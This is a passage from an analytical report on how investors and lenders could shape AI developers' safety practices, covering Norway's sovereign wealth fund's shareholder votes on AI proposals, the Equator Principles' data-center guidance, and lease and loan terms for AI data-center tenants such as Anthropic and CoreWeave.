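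NRK and the fund could therefore agree on how the fund voted every time and still disagree about whether it had been inconsistent. Neither Digi.no nor Moja Norwegia explains how NRK matched proposals with expectations. Their accounts are good evidence that the fund often sides with boards on subjects it says are important, but weaker evidence that any particular vote broke its policy.

A Norwegian environmental group, Future in Our Hands, found something similar in a smaller study of climate votes. In 2024, the fund opposed 17 of 21 climate resolutions at 17 companies, including Shell, BP and TotalEnergies. Three climate lobby groups had identified those 21 as important to support, so they were not a neutral sample. The fund supported 31% of all the shareholder proposals on sustainability that it voted on in the first half of that year.

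IPE (2026), a trade publication for pension investors, reported that the fund backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. The fund may have become less willing to support them, but shareholders may also have put fewer to a vote.

### The fund's defense

Carine Smith Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, answered the criticism by saying that boards know their companies best and that some shareholder proposals are too detailed or represent the interests of particular groups. The fund also considers the whole situation, including what a company is already doing, and may then vote against a proposal. As a minority shareholder, it relies mainly on dialogue with companies. She said the fund's purpose is to increase the savings of future generations of Norwegians.

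The argument that boards know best can't explain much by itself, because NBIM votes against boards' recommendations when it has a clear policy of its own. At Microsoft, it voted against Satya Nadella as a director because he is both chair and chief executive. At Alphabet, it opposed executives' pay. NBIM seems to trust its judgment more on corporate governance than on how companies should handle social risks.

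The objection to detailed proposals is reasonable when shareholders try to dictate a method or a deadline. It is weaker when they request a report on a broad subject, because managers can still decide what to do about the findings. The fund's best argument is that a company may already be doing what the proposal asks, but outsiders can assess this only if the fund says which facts about the company persuaded it.

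Norwegian politicians disagreed about whether they should involve themselves in the votes. Tom Staahle of the right-wing Progress Party said that politicians should not interfere in individual investment decisions. Mímir Kristjánsson of the left-wing Red Party said that every such vote is political, whatever the fund claims. Critics of investor activism make a similar point about votes for social proposals, but a large owner also uses other people's savings to influence a company when it votes against them.

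### How the fund voted on AI in 2026

Alphabet's shareholders voted on six proposals in June 2026 that concerned AI directly or through Google's cloud services. NBIM supported two of them.

| What the proposal asked of Alphabet | The fund's vote |
|---|---|
| Report on risks from governments' use of its cloud and AI services | For |
| Commission an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For |
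| Report on meeting climate goals as AI and data centers use more energy | Against |
| Report on whether its water policies fit its AI development | Against |
| Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Against |
| Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI risks | Against |

In the proposal on governments, formally titled "Report on Customer Data Privacy Risks", a coalition led by Zevin Asset Management asked how gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let customers use its products for "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting", as Nolan reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Zevin wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology and would step in if it found misuse.

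Of the six, this proposal came closest to a question about safety practices, because a developer that can't see how its customers use a model would also struggle to notice a criminal using it to plan a cyberattack. But the proposal was about human rights and government contracts, and Alphabet could have answered it in full without describing how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

NBIM also supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to customers including the CIA, the Pentagon, American immigration agencies and Israel's military. One proposal asked for an outside assessment of how Palantir checks for human rights risks, another for a report on its impact on human rights, and the third for a report on its political spending. NBIM also voted for all seven directors.

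The fund's support was unlikely to decide any of these votes. The misinformation proposal lost heavily at Alphabet. The investors behind the proposal on governments expected it to fail, and it could not have passed unless at least one of Google's founders voted against the board. Palantir's founders also have special voting shares, which give them close to half of the company's votes.

The fund's overall record that season doesn't suggest that it changed its voting much in response to NRK's criticism, which came only weeks before these votes. It supported three of ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet, including one to give every share one vote, and all three at Palantir. At Meta, it supported five of ten, according to ThePrint. It therefore opposed 12 of the 23 proposals, or 52%, close to the 54.6% that NRK found across the technology sector since 2013. Three companies are a small sample,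 and the proposals covered many subjects besides AI.

### What separated the proposals it supported

The fund opposed four AI proposals at Alphabet, even though three of them asked for a report. According to its published reasons, it did so because Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. The fund supported the other two proposals under a guideline that applies when a company's disclosure does not meet the fund's needs as an investor.

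An outsider can learn from these explanations which test the fund applied, but not what it found at each company, because they are standard paragraphs from the fund's voting guidelines. The fund gave the same reason, word for word, for opposing the proposals on water, training data and the audit committee, as well as one on American immigration policy. It repeated another paragraph for every shareholder proposal it supported at Palantir, including the one on political spending.

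The fund's 2023 position on AI starts with board accountability, so its vote against making Alphabet's audit committee formally responsible for AI looks inconsistent. But Alphabet had recently created a separate board committee on risk and compliance, and the fund may have thought that was enough. It may also have objected to shareholders choosing which committee should oversee AI. Either reason would be consistent with its expectations, but the standard paragraph mentions neither.

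The fund doesn't simply follow other investors either. At Alphabet, it supported the misinformation proposal but opposed the one about outside data, which won more votes.

Most of the proposals it backed concerned harm that customers or users could do with a product. Those it opposed were about the energy, water and data AI uses, or about which directors oversee AI. Two of the proposals it backed also included a request for an outside assessment, which fits its call for independent verification of AI systems. This pattern comes from only a few votes, so it could easily be a coincidence.

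If the pattern is real, the fund might support a request for Alphabet to commission an outside assessment of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It would probably oppose a proposal to delay a particular model, because under its guidelines it votes against proposals that appear to impose a strategy on the company.

### Whether dialogue works better than votes

The fund's preference for dialogue makes some sense for an owner of its size. It owns about 1% of the largest technology companies, according to Digi.no. At Alphabet, an investor with 1% of the voting shares not held by the founders has less than 0.5% of the votes. In a private meeting, an investor can ask follow-up questions and explain what would satisfy it, which it can't do on a voting form.

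But the fund's vote can matter more than its share of the votes suggests. Nolan reported that the proposal on governments gained momentum when the fund announced its support. The coalition of more than 40 investors behind that proposal directly held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. A 1% stake would be worth about $44 billion, twenty times as much. The fund also publishes its voting intentions early, so other investors can see them before they vote. Astri Sjoner of Amnesty rejected the argument that the fund has only one vote in a hundred, and the Alphabet case partly supports her.

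An owner can also both talk to managers and vote against them. The coalition asked to meet Alphabet's managers after the company opposed its proposal, and hoped the vote would lead to a proper review even if the proposal failed. The fund says it often considers meetings and votes together, and NBIM's *Our voting* describes voting as "one of our most important rights and tools". Managers might be less open with an owner that votes against them, but the fund already accepts that risk when it opposes executives' pay.

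To check whether dialogue works, outsiders would need to know what the fund asked for, when it asked, and what each company did afterwards. They would also need to know what similar companies did without being asked. Suppose the fund asks ten AI companies to publish their safety test results, and six do so within two years. If five of ten similar companies that it never contacted do the same, dialogue may have changed the decision of only one company. The fund's annual reports give totals for its meetings and describe selected cases, which is evidence that the conversations take place but not that they achieve more than votes would.

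The fund may already have some of the missing information. Norges Bank Investment Management says in its latest responsible-investment report that AI tools help it evaluate its engagement with companies. It could publish what it asked of each large AI developer and whether the company agreed, perhaps after a delay to protect ongoing talks. Until it does, the public has to trust that the fund did not miss a chance to influence a company by voting against a proposal.

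Companies may also take dialogue more seriously if they think the owner could sell. Norway has placed the fund under interim ethics rules while it revises the old ones. According to *Etisk forvaltning av «Oljefondet»* (Grova, 2026), a report for the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, one argument for the revision was that the old rules might have forced the fund to exclude large technology companies. If the government doesn't want the fund to sell those companies, their managers have less reason to fear that it will.

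Norway's oil fund now uses AI models to screen roughly 7,000 companies in its holdings, and in March 2026 it said it would eventually let AI make some investment decisions, according to doi.dk's *Norwegian oil fund will let AI make investment decisions in the future* (2026). There is no public evidence that the screening checks how safely AI developers test or release their models.

### Owners that file proposals themselves

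Some other asset owners file proposals as well as vote. The Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada filed the audit committee proposal that the Norwegian fund opposed. Both institutions want boards to oversee AI, but the Canadian plan wanted that duty written into a committee's charter, while the Norwegian fund saw no significant gap to fill.

The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension led a human rights proposal at Meta's 2024 meeting, with the Norwegian financial group Storebrand and the asset manager Amundi as co-filers. They wanted Meta to be more open about how it prevents harms such as hate speech on Facebook and Instagram. The proposal failed, which Storebrand's *Shareholder Resolution at Meta AGM* (2024) attributes partly to opposition from Meta's managers.

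Filing a proposal takes more work than voting for someone else's and commits the owner to a public position before it knows how others will vote, so it is better evidence that the owner takes the subject seriously. But owners choose which proposals to file, so one filing doesn't show that an owner votes consistently on the hundreds of other proposals it receives.

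## What the Equator Principles ask of a data-center loan

A bank can question a project before lending any money, whereas shareholders can vote only on what reaches the ballot. For large construction projects, many banks do this under the voluntary Equator Principles, which ten financial institutions launched in 2003. Members agree not to finance projects that don't comply. The current version, Equator Principles (2020), covers environmental and social risks in every industry, so a member applies the same ten principles to a data center as to a mine or a dam. Lenders therefore already have a procedure for checking whether a borrower might harm outsiders, and for calling a default if the borrower breaks its promises, although nobody designed it for AI models.

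### Which financing it covers

The Equator Principles cover five kinds of financing. Project finance, and advice on arranging it, count if the whole project costs at least $10 million, which any large data center does. A corporate loan counts if most of the money goes to a project the borrower controls, the loan lasts at least two years, and both the whole loan and the bank's own share of it are at least $50 million. Short-term bridge loans count if the borrower expects to replace them with project finance or such a corporate loan. Members also keep existing environmental and social commitments in place when they refinance a project or fund its sale, but only if construction is unfinished.

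*The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (Equator Principles Association, 2020) gives the example of a $500 million loan, of which the borrower spends $300 million on a new wind farm. The Equator Principles cover this loan because more than half of it goes to the project, but they don't cover a three-year loan of the same size for general corporate purposes with no new project. A technology company that borrows on its own credit and spreads the money across its business can therefore build data centers without a lender applying the principles.

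Much of the AI financing described earlier seems to fall outside the framework for similar reasons. Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility is not tied to one project. The $63 billion deal for Broadcom chips resembles asset finance and leasing, which the framework excludes from its definition of project-related corporate loans. The five products also don't include shares or bonds, such as the $14 billion of bonds that Bank of America sold for the campus in Michigan. A lender that refinances a finished data center has no duty under the framework, even though the tenant may already be training models there.

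There is no good public figure for the share of AI construction that the framework does not cover. It is probably large, because the biggest technology companies still pay for much of their construction with income, share sales and ordinary bonds.

### From the first review to the loan contract

A bank first puts the project in one of three categories. Category A projects could do significant harm that is "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B projects could do limited harm, mostly at one site, that the borrower can largely reverse with ordinary measures. Category C projects carry little or no risk.

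The borrower then assesses the risks and proposes ways to reduce or compensate for them. A category A project needs a full environmental and social impact assessment, which should cover human rights, and a separate climate risk assessment. If the project will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, the borrower must also compare it with lower-emission alternatives.

In 35 wealthy "designated" countries, including the United States, the bank mainly checks that the project complies with national law. Elsewhere it applies the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. Even in a designated country, the bank must consider whether the project has specific risks that call for using those international standards as guidance. In any country, the bank may add its own requirements.

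For category A and riskier category B projects, a consultant independent of the borrower reviews its assessment, plans and records of talks with local people. The consultant must have expertise in the kinds of risk the project carries. If the project falls short, the bank and borrower agree on a plan to fix the gaps. The borrower must also set up a way for workers and nearby communities to complain.

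These commitments become enforceable when the borrower promises in the loan contract to keep them. The borrower agrees to obey environmental and social laws, follow its management plans and report to the bank at least once a year. An independent consultant monitors compliance for as long as the loan is outstanding, or outside experts verify the borrower's own reports. If the borrower breaks a promise, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If the borrower is still not complying when the agreed grace period ends, the bank may call an event of default.

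A lender that cared about AI safety would want much the same sequence, with an evaluator in place of the environmental consultant. The main obstacle is that the assessment is about harm to workers, the environment and "affected communities", which the framework defines as local communities that the project directly affects. That definition excludes a hospital that hackers attack with a model running in a data center 5,000 miles away.

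### What makes a data center high-risk

Arup, an engineering consultancy, wrote the data-center guidance that Equator Principles (2026) released in May. It helps banks apply the framework's existing requirements and adds no new ones. Because data centers use so much power and water, banks should assume that one could do significant harm until the borrower shows otherwise.

The guidance gives ten typical characteristics of a category A data center, which fall under seven subjects.

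| Subject | What points toward category A |
|---|---|
| Land | An undeveloped site, a site in or near a sensitive area, or land purchases that displace homes or livelihoods |
| Power | Extensive new substations or power lines, or new fossil-fuel generation that runs all the time |
| Water | Water-intensive cooling where water is scarce |
| Emissions | Electricity from a high-carbon grid |
| Efficiency | Poor ratings for the use of energy, water or carbon |
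| Labor | A large workforce that may need temporary housing and strain local services |
| Supply chain | Risks to workers' and other human rights at suppliers |

Nothing on this list concerns the models inside the building. Suppose a developer builds two identical data centers on neighboring plots. One stores films for a streaming service, and the other trains a model that could help someone design a biological weapon. If they use the same power and water, a bank that relies on this list would put them in the same category. The list is not exhaustive, so a bank could decide on its own that the model justifies category A.

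Arup's guidance discusses AI mainly as a source of demand for electricity and cooling. It describes "neocloud" data centers, built specifically for AI, and warns that AI facilities can increase their power use rapidly. This focus is understandable because the people who apply the framework are mostly specialists in environmental and social impact. After the members' meeting in October 2025, *The Main Thing Is to Keep the Main Thing*, from the impact assessment association IAIA, reported very high interest in AI data centers but questioned whether they raised any distinctive problems apart from their scale.

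### Who uses the data center, and for what

Section 3.8.5 of the guidance, two paragraphs on the use of data, comes closest to addressing the tenant's conduct. It covers social risks that data centers may pose to privacy, data governance and freedom of expression, particularly where the law lets authorities intercept communications, restrict content, shut down networks or demand data stored in a particular place. These are mostly risks that governments will misuse the infrastructure. The section doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks by AI agents or loss of control.

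It adds that data center operators "typically do not control the downstream use" of services or content that other companies host there. That is true of a business that rents space to hundreds of customers and can't see what runs on their machines. The point is less persuasive when one frontier developer rents the whole site, because that tenant decides which models to train and release. When a developer owns and operates the data center, the borrower may also be the company that controls the models.

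Under the section, banks should consider these risks in proportion to the circumstances, including "the nature of the Borrower's clients and intended uses". A bank can therefore cite the guidance when asking who the tenant is and what the tenant will do. But each bank makes its own decision about data use and the center's intended purpose, in line with its list of excluded or sensitive industries.

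The answer then depends on lists written for other purposes. A bank that refuses to finance certain weapons might turn down a data center built for a weapons program. But if its list doesn't mention frontier AI, it would have no standard for judging a developer with poor safeguards, no matter how much it learned about the tenant. Members also received technical material that is not public, according to Equator Principles (2026), so they may have more detailed advice on this.

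### One campus, step by step

The guidance includes an invented example that resembles a real AI campus. The example campus has ten buildings with one gigawatt of computing capacity, on undeveloped land in a dry region of a designated country. The borrower builds the campus and leases it to a technology company. Gas plants supply power until a renewable energy farm is ready in the third year. Construction has already started, but nobody has consulted the small communities nearby.

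The bank puts the campus in category A and requires an impact assessment, although national law doesn't. It also applies international standards on water and community health because it considers national law insufficient for this project's risks. Its other demands include proper consultation and a plan for managing the gas plants, the substation and the energy farm, which other companies may own.

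If the tenant is a frontier AI developer, the bank could ask about it at the points shown in the table. The questions are invented, and the Equator Principles don't require any of them.

| Step | A question about the tenant |
|---|---|
| Check against the bank's own exclusion list | Who will use the campus, and will they train frontier models there? |
| Choice of category | Could those models do severe or irreversible harm? |
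| Impact and human rights assessment | Who outside the area could the models harm? |
| Choice of standards | Which safety laws and published policies does the tenant follow? |
| Talks with local people | What has the borrower told residents about the tenant's work? |
| Independent review | Has anyone with expertise in AI examined the tenant's safeguards? |
| Review of the lease | What must the tenant tell the borrower, and can the borrower audit it? |
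| Loan covenants | Which facts about the tenant can the borrower promise to report? |
| Yearly monitoring | Has the tenant had a serious incident since the last report? |
| Loan for an expansion | Has the tenant's safety record changed since the first loan? |

The bank's questions about intended use and the lease have the clearest basis. The guidance suggests asking which activities the borrower doesn't control, how much they matter, and whether contracts with tenants contain environmental and social obligations. In the example, the bank checks whether the lease gives the borrower audit rights and regular reports. The borrower would use these to track the tenant's water consumption, but they could also cover safety incidents.

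When setting standards, the bank could use its freedom to add requirements for a project's specific risks. Choosing a category based on AI risks would be harder. "Irreversible or unprecedented" describes the worst of them well, but the categories are for environmental and social impacts, and the guidance interprets them in terms of land, water and power. The independent reviewer might also be unable to assess these risks, since a consultant who can judge a water plan may know nothing about testing a model.

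Banks have the most influence while the borrower is still choosing a site and negotiating contracts, and little once the data center is operating. Yet lenders usually want to see a signed lease before they pay out, so the tenant may have settled the lease terms before the bank asks anything. Large technology companies also tend to dictate terms to their landlords. According to the guidance, their leases set environmental requirements for the developer that builds the site, along with reporting duties and audit rights.

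A lender's review can leave out even the tenant's carbon emissions. If the campus ran at full capacity on gas power that emitted 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 3.5 million tonnes a year, 35 times the threshold for comparing alternatives. But the tenant controls the computers, and under the guidance, the borrower typically doesn't have to count emissions from activities outside its control. A bank could still insist on counting them, because the framework itself refers to energy "used by the Project". If lenders can miss the tenant's carbon emissions, which the framework was partly written to address, they are unlikely to learn much about its AI models unless they set out to. Whether a loan could require the tenant to act on what they learn is a separate question of contract drafting.

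### Which banks have left

The framework had 126 members in June 2026, down from 138, according to *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), a page by the campaign group BankTrack. Most of the decline came from departures in 2024, many of them by American banks. Some institutions have joined since, including Germany's Commerzbank in 2025 and Sweden's export credit agency in September 2026 (Equator Principles, 2026).

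A fall of 9% understates the loss, because the banks that had left by March 2024 included four of the largest in the United States: JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reports that all four said they would still be informed by the principles. Citi had previously boasted of being a founding signatory, according to Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024). Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reports that the four banks left after changes to the organization's governance and membership rules.

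At least two of the four have financed major AI sites since then. Bank of America sold the bonds for the Michigan campus, and JPMorgan lent billions of dollars for the complex in Abilene, Texas. There is no public ranking of data-center lenders by membership, so the share of the market that the departures removed from the Principles is unknown.

Nordea, a large Nordic bank, left the Equator Principles in April 2026. It said its own procedures already covered environmental and social risks, so it no longer needed the outside commitment. A bank that leaves can still check projects carefully, but outsiders lose its annual reports and the common standard they could hold it to.

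When many banks share a loan, the project still has to comply with the Equator Principles if the borrower wants money from even one member, whatever the other lenders think. The borrower can avoid this by replacing that member with a non-member, which became easier when four of the largest American banks left the Principles.

Members also can't agree to refuse financing to a developer they consider dangerous. The Equator Principles' competition-law rules forbid any "collective boycott" of a client, sector or project, and each bank must decide for itself what to finance and on what terms. Members could perhaps add AI safety to their common standards, as they added climate risk in 2020, without agreeing to reject any client. This would require a vote, and a revision takes years. BankTrack notes that the organization announced a review in 2023 but has published no timetable for it.

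### Whether the framework changes projects

To show that the framework changes projects, a study would have to compare projects that members financed with similar ones that other banks financed, or track projects that members turned down. The public records are of little use for either. Members report only deals that have closed, so rejected projects don't appear. They need the client's consent to publish a project's name, and many names are missing. Bridge loans have no specific reporting requirements, according to the Equator Principles' *EPFI Reporting Database*.

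The reports also contain little information about data centers. Equator Principles' *Siam Commercial Bank (2025)* lists 13 project finance deals, three in power and ten in "others". This breakdown doesn't show how many of the ten, if any, were data centers.

Research on the banks themselves gives only indirect evidence. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam's *Banking on the Equator* (2007) compared banks that had adopted the principles with banks that hadn't, and found that the adopters had stronger social and environmental policies. The principles may have improved those policies, or banks with good policies may have been more likely to join. In either case, the finding doesn't show that any mine or pipeline was built differently.

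In 2020, BankTrack looked for evidence of community consultation and complaint procedures at 37 projects that members had financed in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. Evidence of at least one was missing for 24 projects, including 16 where BankTrack found neither. The group chose risky sectors, had campaigned against many such projects, and made no comparison with projects financed by other banks. Some procedures may also have existed without a public record. But people can't use a complaint procedure they can't find, so the result is still hard to reconcile with consistent enforcement.

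A smaller BankTrack study of nine projects reported that affected communities found the consultation unsatisfactory and could not get redress. Nine cases are too few to establish how common these failures are, but they show that a project can pass a bank's review and still leave local people without a remedy.

The best-known failure is the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, which members financed despite opposition from Indigenous groups. The campaign that followed helped bring about the 2020 revision, but BankTrack argued that the new version was unlikely to stop members from financing a similar pipeline. In countries such as the United States, a consultant must evaluate the consultation with Indigenous peoples, but members did not explicitly promise to respect those peoples' consent in all circumstances.

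Critics' main complaint about enforcement is that no authority oversees the banks. The central office doesn't verify members' reports or how they apply the principles, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. It would struggle to do so with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff and an annual fee of £7,500 per member (Equator Principles, *Our Strategy*). With 126 members, the fee raises about £945,000 a year, less than it would cost to investigate many billion-dollar projects around the world.

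Full members must have an independent review at least every three years and publish a summary. The reviewer checks the bank's procedures using a sample of deals, which could reveal a bank that ignores its own rules but may miss a badly run project outside the sample. Seventy-nine civil society groups and their partners called in 2019 for a central body to hear complaints. The Equator Principles Association said it would consider one, but its current chair has since said it won't happen, according to BankTrack. People who think a bank has misapplied the principles therefore have to take their complaint to the bank, a court or the press.

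## Could a data-center loan reach the conduct of the AI tenant?

A bank that finances a data center signs the loan contract with the project company, not the AI tenant. It may also sign an agreement with the tenant, but that normally covers what happens to the lease if the bank takes over the building. To influence how the tenant develops AI, the bank could refuse to finance certain tenants, have the project company put safety duties in the lease, or make the tenant's conduct a term of the loan.

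| Place for the requirement | Who promises what | Who learns of a breach | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's exclusion list | The bank commits itself not to finance certain tenants, and the borrower tells it who will use the site | The bank, if it asks before signing | The borrower loses the loan, and the bank loses the profit on it |
| The lease | The tenant promises the project company that it will follow safety rules | The project company, if the tenant must report or allow audits | The tenant pays any penalty, but the project company and its lenders lose the rent if it leaves |
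| A loan covenant | The project company makes promises to the bank about the tenant | The bank, if the project company finds out and reports it | The project company's owners first, then the bank |

### Turning a tenant away before lending

The Equator Principles guidance leaves a data center's purpose to each bank's own exclusion list, so a bank could decide on its own to exclude developers that have no published rule for delaying a dangerous model. Developers would have good reason to believe a threat to refuse a loan, because the bank would lose only the profit it would have made. They would have less reason to worry if another bank was ready to lend.

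An exclusion list may also lose its effect soon after the loan begins. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that worked on the Hyperion and Michigan financings, describes the usual sequence. A bank or private credit fund pays for construction, and the project company repays it by selling bonds once the data center has a stable income. The bondholders may have no exclusion list. A tenant that passed the bank's check could also weaken its safety policy a year later, and the lenders could respond only if a contract allowed it.

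### What a data-center lease already forbids

In August 2025, the data center company Applied Digital leased a 150-megawatt building to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computers for AI. The lease, published in Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), allows "general datacenter use". Its specific limits on that use bar CoreWeave from damaging the building or interfering with radio, television or telephone signals. Neither limit concerns what the computers run. The public copy leaves out the building rules, which may contain other limits, but the landlord can't change those rules in a way that interferes with the permitted use.

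The lease also requires CoreWeave to make sure that its use of the building complies with the law. If a tenant with this lease used the building to train a model prohibited by law, the landlord could give it notice and end the lease if the tenant didn't fix the problem in time. The tenant would get longer if it had started a fix that needed more time. The clause would be little use against a developer whose safeguards were weak but lawful. It might not cover a developer that broke a law on reporting incidents either, since the tenant could argue that the law governs its reporting and not its use of the building.

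The landlord also promised not to do anything that would result in a law limiting the permitted use. It could therefore breach the lease by successfully campaigning for government restrictions on what data centers may run.

In several respects, this lease restricts the landlord more than the tenant. Applied Digital can't sell the building to one of CoreWeave's competitors, and it must obtain outside security certifications within six months of the first hall opening. Outside audits are therefore already normal in such contracts, and a safety clause would apply them to the tenant. But a tenant with enough bargaining power to get these terms could probably refuse a safety clause.

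The landlord has less reason to ask for one because CoreWeave agreed to cover claims that outsiders bring over its use of the building, subject to exceptions redacted from the public copy. If the victim of a cyberattack sued the landlord, CoreWeave might have to pay. The lenders' main risk would then be that CoreWeave could no longer afford the rent.

### Why lenders want rent without conditions

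Lenders want the rent to be paid whatever happens between landlord and tenant. Clifford Chance advises landlords not to let a tenant leave for convenience, and to make any right to end the lease early conditional on a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. It also recommends a "triple-net" lease, under which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. CoreWeave may leave early only if it pays all the base rent due for the rest of the term. It must pay rent without deductions, except in stated cases, such as after a fire.

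Suppose a project earns $1.2 billion a year from its lease and owes $0.9 billion a year in debt payments. The tenant pays the running costs, so all the rent is available for the debt and the debt service cover ratio is 1.33. The table shows the effect of a safety remedy that interrupts the rent.

| What happens during the year | Rent received | Cover ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| The tenant pays in full | $1.2 billion | 1.33 |
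| The tenant pays nothing for three months | $0.9 billion | 1.00 |
| The landlord evicts the tenant, and a new one starts paying the same rent after six months | $0.6 billion | 0.67 |
| The landlord evicts the tenant and finds no replacement | $0 | 0 |

If the loan sets a minimum ratio of 1.2, the project can lose only $120 million, just over five weeks' rent, before it breaches the loan. If it evicted the tenant, it would still owe $75 million a month.

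Suppose the tenant breaks a promise to test a model before releasing it, and the lease allows eviction. The lender estimates that if the tenant stays, there is a 1% chance of an incident that stops the rent for a year. Tolerating the breach therefore puts an expected $9 million of debt payments at risk, while evicting the tenant could interrupt $900 million. The tenant can work this out too, so it has little reason to fear eviction.

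The threat is more believable when data centers are scarce. If a new tenant moved in after one month and paid 10% more, the project would receive $1.21 billion that year, slightly more than before. Another developer might well want the space, since Anthropic reports more customer demand than its computing power can meet, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware. But the old tenant would have to remove its machines and the new one would have to install its own. If that took four months, the project would receive only $0.88 billion that year, even at the higher rent, and the ratio would be 0.98.

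Unconditional rent has one advantage for safety. A tenant that pauses training still owes rent, so a data-center lender has little reason to oppose the pause as long as the tenant can pay. The developer, as the tenant, bears the cost of the pause. Reuters reported that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending of at least $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

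### A covenant about someone else's conduct

A project company can't guarantee that its tenant will never release a dangerous model, because it doesn't control the tenant. It can promise to report what it learns, to enforce the safety terms in the lease, and not to weaken them without the lender's consent. The Equator Principles guidance recommends a table of each party's duties so that the contracts don't leave environmental and social problems without a responsible party, and a lender could add AI safety to the table.

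A loan covenant without a matching lease term would punish the wrong company. If the loan treated a serious AI incident as an event of default but the lease didn't mention incidents, the project company's owners could lose the building to the lender while the tenant stayed. Under CoreWeave's lease, for example, a lender that forecloses must let the tenant stay if the tenant has not defaulted on the lease. The lender would then own a building occupied by the same developer, with no more power over the developer's models than before.

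The project company may also be the last party to learn of a breach. CoreWeave's landlord measures the building's electricity use because it passes the cost on to CoreWeave. It might guess from the readings that a large training run was under way, but it couldn't tell which model the tenant was training or what the model could do. The covenant would therefore depend on reports from the tenant or an external evaluator, and the lease would have to require them.

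### Anthropic as an indirect and a direct tenant

Anthropic is an indirect tenant at River Bend in Louisiana. Hut 8, an energy infrastructure company, owns the site and has leased its first 245 megawatts for 15 years to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will run the computers for Anthropic. The lease is worth $7 billion, and Google is backing the payments, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal*. Yellow reports that the lease is triple-net and that J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs are providing financing. Bond investors have also put money into the project, and they depend on Fluidstack's rent and Google's support.

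TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* includes an agreement for another Google-backed Fluidstack site, in Abernathy, Texas, that shows how such support can work. The landlord must tell Google about any default before trying to end Fluidstack's lease, and Google may fix the problem itself. BriefGlance's *TeraWulf Lands Google-Backed Financing for Texas AI Data Center* puts the contracted revenue at $9.5 billion over 25 years and Google's support at $1.3 billion.

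If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay, the landlord and Google have 90 days to agree on a new tenant. If they can't, Google owes rent for those 90 days, possibly at a discount. Google must then either take over the lease or pay a termination fee, which also lets it acquire a stake in the landlord. During the first six years, Google can choose the fee only if the installed equipment would use less than half of the site's planned power.

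Unsafe conduct does not start this process. A landlord that evicted Fluidstack over a safety breach while the rent was still arriving could be left with no tenant and a dispute with Google over whether Google owed anything. A lender with this kind of protection would have good reason to prevent the eviction.

Anthropic is a direct tenant in a Texas project led by Nexus Data Centers. Google agreed to guarantee four of Anthropic's leases there, along with contracts for power from an on-site gas plant, according to Quartz (2026). In return, Google is expected to receive about 20% of the project. Lenders are providing a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, and Google limited its guarantees to the minimum they required. The lenders could therefore demand promises from a company outside the lease, but the reported promises concern payment rather than Anthropic's conduct.

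Because Anthropic itself is the tenant in Texas, a safety duty could go directly into its leases. The best time to add one is before signing. Clifford Chance warns that developers and their lawyers "no longer hold the pen" after signing, so lenders who later refinance the bridge loan would probably need Anthropic's consent to change its duties.

### Remedies that cost the lender less

A lender unwilling to risk losing the rent could instead refuse to finance an expansion. River Bend could grow to 2,295 megawatts, more than nine times the size of its first phase, so most of its potential capacity still needs financing. Fluidstack has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 megawatts of later capacity. If the lender refused, it would keep receiving payments on the first loan and lose only the profit on the next. The threat would be weak if another lender could finance the expansion, but stronger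 if the first loan required the original lender's consent to any new debt on the site. It would not affect models the tenant already runs there.

Higher reserves protect the lender but may not affect the tenant. The project in the example has $300 million left each year after its debt payments, which would normally go to its owners. After a safety breach, the lender could make the project keep that money until it had saved six months of debt payments, or $450 million. This would take 18 months and cost the tenant nothing. The lease could put pressure on the tenant by requiring it to deposit three months' rent, or $300 million, until it fixed the breach. If the tenant borrowed the deposit at 7%, it would pay $21 million a year in interest.

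A parent guarantee could make the threat of eviction more credible if it covered lost rent after a safety breach, but it also gives the lender less reason to monitor the tenant. Fluidstack took a ten-year lease from Cipher Mining at Barber Lake, another Texas site. Google initially backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025), and later agreed to add $333 million. The Block's *Cipher Mining lands full-site Fluidstack lease* reports that Cipher planned to sell another $333 million of notes to private investors, bringing its debt in that series to about $1.73 billion. Google's guarantee would then be almost as large as the debt.

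A guarantor has more reason than the lender to care about the tenant's conduct, and could demand safety promises in return for its support. Google already has this kind of leverage over Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Forkast, and competes with it. It might therefore avoid a safety condition that would reduce the value of its stake, or use one to hold back a rival's model.

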